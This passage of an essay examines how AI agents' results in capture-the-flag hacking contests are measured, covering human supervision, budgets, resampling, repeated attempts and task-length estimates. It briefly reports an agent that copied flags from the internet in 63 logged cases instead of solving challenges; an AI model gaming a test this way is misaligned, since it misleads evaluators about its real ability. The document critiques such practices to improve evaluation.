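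The human opponents in fixed-puzzle contests have also changed. sylvie, who helped run a student contest in 2026, wrote that much of the community thought teams could no longer place well in DiceGang's qualifier that year without having language models do at least some of the work. As at Codegate, an agent's place in such a contest is a poor measure of how it compares with people working without language models.

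LakeCTF, a contest run at the Swiss university EPFL, banned generative AI completely. One of its founders told EPFL that players enjoyed seeing the differences in skill and preparation between teams. If players obey it, a ban makes placements a better measure of people, but it also excludes autonomous agents. Organizers who want to compare agents with people could give the agents the same challenges on a separate scoreboard.

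### Unequal resources

Rankings rarely show what each team spent. BSidesSF did not even limit team size, and its organizers said such a limit would be unenforceable. Include Security's author took part with a $100-a-month subscription, which provided just enough model use for the whole contest. The author thought that beating the fastest teams would have required paying for more agents, better agents and faster processors.

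DARPA reduced this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by giving the finalists equal budgets. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the tournament, each of the seven teams received $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. The equal funding makes it easier to attribute a difference in score to the systems' design, although some teams may still have had more staff or preparation time.

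Human help is even harder to measure. Petrov and Volkov described the agents at AI vs Humans as fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote that CAI played in a "mostly autonomous setup, with minimal human supervision." Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that people oversaw the AI teams at NeuroGrid. "Minimal human supervision" could describe someone who only restarts a crashed program and contributes very little, or someone who notices that an agent is pursuing the wrong idea and may be responsible for the flag.

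### One contest is one sample

A contest uses a small selection of the challenges its organizers could have written. With a different selection, teams of similar ability might have finished in a different order. Resampling the challenges gives a rough idea of how likely that is.

Take an imaginary contest with ten challenges of equal value:

| Challenges | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | solved | solved |
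| 5 to 7 | solved | failed |
| 8 and 9 | failed | solved |
| 10 | failed | failed |

Team A wins 7 to 6. If the organizers had left out one of challenges 5, 6 and 7, the teams would have tied, and if they had left out two, Team B would have won.

Resampling the contest means drawing ten times from ten slips of paper, each with a challenge number on it, and putting the slip back after each draw. Some challenges will appear more than once and others not at all. One possible draw is 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10. Team A solves five of these and Team B solves seven, so Team B wins.

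Over all possible draws, Team A wins 59% of the time, Team B wins 25% of the time, and they tie 16% of the time. The original result is therefore weak evidence that Team A is better. With 100 challenges in the same proportions, Team A would win 70 to 60, but Team B would still win in about 7% of draws.

This method assumes that the contest's challenges are typical of the ones the organizers might have used. It also treats each success or failure as fixed, although an agent that solved a challenge once might fail on a second attempt, and a person might have failed because they were tired. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the method estimates. Attack-defense contests add uncertainty because one team's choices change the conditions for every other team.

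A single challenge could have changed some real results, including CAI's sixth place at Dragos and A\*0\*E's two-point win in the 2020 DEF CON final. The gap between PPP and Mayhem in 2016 is much less likely to be due to luck, but nobody can calculate how much less likely without separate scores for each program.

### Other ways to measure performance

Organizers could publish which challenges each team solved and when. Readers could then apply their own weights, resample the results, or check whether agents and people failed at the same challenges. Even a solve rate depends on whether it counts challenges or flags. Cyber Apocalypse had 62 challenges containing 77 flags. CAI solved 20 of the challenges, or 32%, but captured 30 of the flags, or 39%.

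A solve rate also depends on whether the tasks are new. Shapira describes CTFusion, a study in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a public test set but only 6.3% in live contests. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty. But when the researchers gave one agent web search, its score on the public set roughly doubled, and they found 63 cases in the logs where it had copied a flag from the internet.

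Organizers could measure defense by comparing each team's network with an undefended copy. If a team passes 80% of its service checks and the undefended copy passes 70%, the team has prevented a third of the failures. If the copy passes only 30%, the team has prevented about 71% of them. The red team would have to treat the copy like any other network, but attackers who realized that nobody was defending it might ignore it or wreck it for fun. The comparison would also leave out written reports, which earned Claude's agents many of their points.

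Repeated runs, like those at Zero Energy, measure reliability. But readers need to know whether a published score counts every attempt or only the best one. If an agent has a probability *p* of solving a challenge, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Balassone and colleagues complained that Anthropic had used up to 30 attempts on some challenges in its own tests without reporting the cost. The number of attempts matters less for a system that usually succeeds the first time. Shapira reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of one set of professional-level challenges with one attempt each and 97.0% with ten.

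Repetition works less well for people, who remember the puzzles they have solved, and few teams would play a three-day final twelve times.

### How long would a person need?

Task length in human time offers a more intuitive scale. The research group METR developed the method for software tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task takes people, fit a curve to an AI system's success rate at different lengths, and find the length at which the system succeeds half the time. One form of the curve is:

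chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the system solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Petrov and Volkov used this method to get their 2025 estimate of about an hour. That figure is now outdated, since models have completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour test network.

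The human times are less precise than they seem. Hack The Box used the median time from when participants first opened a challenge to when they submitted its flag. That time can include meals, sleep and work on other challenges, which makes a task look longer than it is. The median also leaves out everyone who gave up, so if three experts solve a challenge in 40 minutes and 500 other people fail, it counts as a 40-minute task.

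The result also depends on whose times the researchers use. Petrov and Volkov tried different groups, from the best teams to a much wider range, and got estimates of a similar order of magnitude. They describe the hour in their text as a median participant's effort, but they labeled the main graph as showing the top 1% of human teams. The difference matters because a task that takes an expert an hour is considerably harder than one that takes a beginner an hour.

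### What entrants should disclose

Shapira proposes that anyone who publishes an AI result should describe the conditions behind it. Combined with the problems above, the list would include:

- how many teams registered and how many solved something, the scores of the teams just above and below, and the tie-break rule
- which tasks the system solved, whether solutions were already public, and whether it had internet access
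- the models and tools, the number of agents running at once, the limits on time and computing, and the total cost
- when the system started and stopped, how many attempts it made at each task, and every occasion on which a person intervened
- any other contests the developer entered with the same system

Xi and colleagues show how organizers could check some of this. Their contest accepted a flag only if the team also submitted its conversations with the model or a full record of the agent's actions. If a record gave the right answer without showing how the agent found it, the team got no points for that challenge. But reading these records takes a lot of work, and companies may not want to reveal how their agents operate.

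Even a short disclosure would tell readers much more than "top 5% of teams." CAI's makers could have written that it solved 19 of 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges in three hours with some human supervision, and came 20th among 158 active teams, behind 19 that solved all 20. That is still an impressive result for March 2025.

### The case for placements

Placements have advantages over most other measures. The challenges in a good contest are new, so a model can't have seen the answers during training. Anthropic gave this as one reason for entering Claude. It added that a contest of a few days leaves too little time to update a model, so the result accurately shows what the model can do at the time. Contest organizers also choose the challenges and publish the ranking whether or not the company likes it, while a company testing its own system can keep changing the instructions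 or the test until it gets the result it wants.

Contests also attract skilled opponents who are hard to recruit any other way. Some human teams at AI vs Humans solved challenges as fast as the agents did. When Petrov and Volkov asked how, players credited years of competitive experience, and one said he played for internationally ranked teams. Researchers who paid participants to work through a list of test questions would probably attract less skilled people, who would also try less hard.

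A public scoreboard also makes exaggeration easier to catch. Veria Labs reported that its agents had solved all 52 challenges at BSidesSF and taken first place. Shapira noted that CTFtime's standings confirm this but also show fifteen other teams with the same score.

A developer can still decide which contests to enter and which results to advertise. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that Claude solved nothing in two expert contests, since few people would have known otherwise. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI for offensive security to AI vs Humans, expecting them to want the publicity. None took part, and most never replied. The only startup that competed was CAI's maker, which had volunteered. The nine may have had no need to prove themselves in public, as Petrov and Volkov suggested, or they may have expected to do badly.
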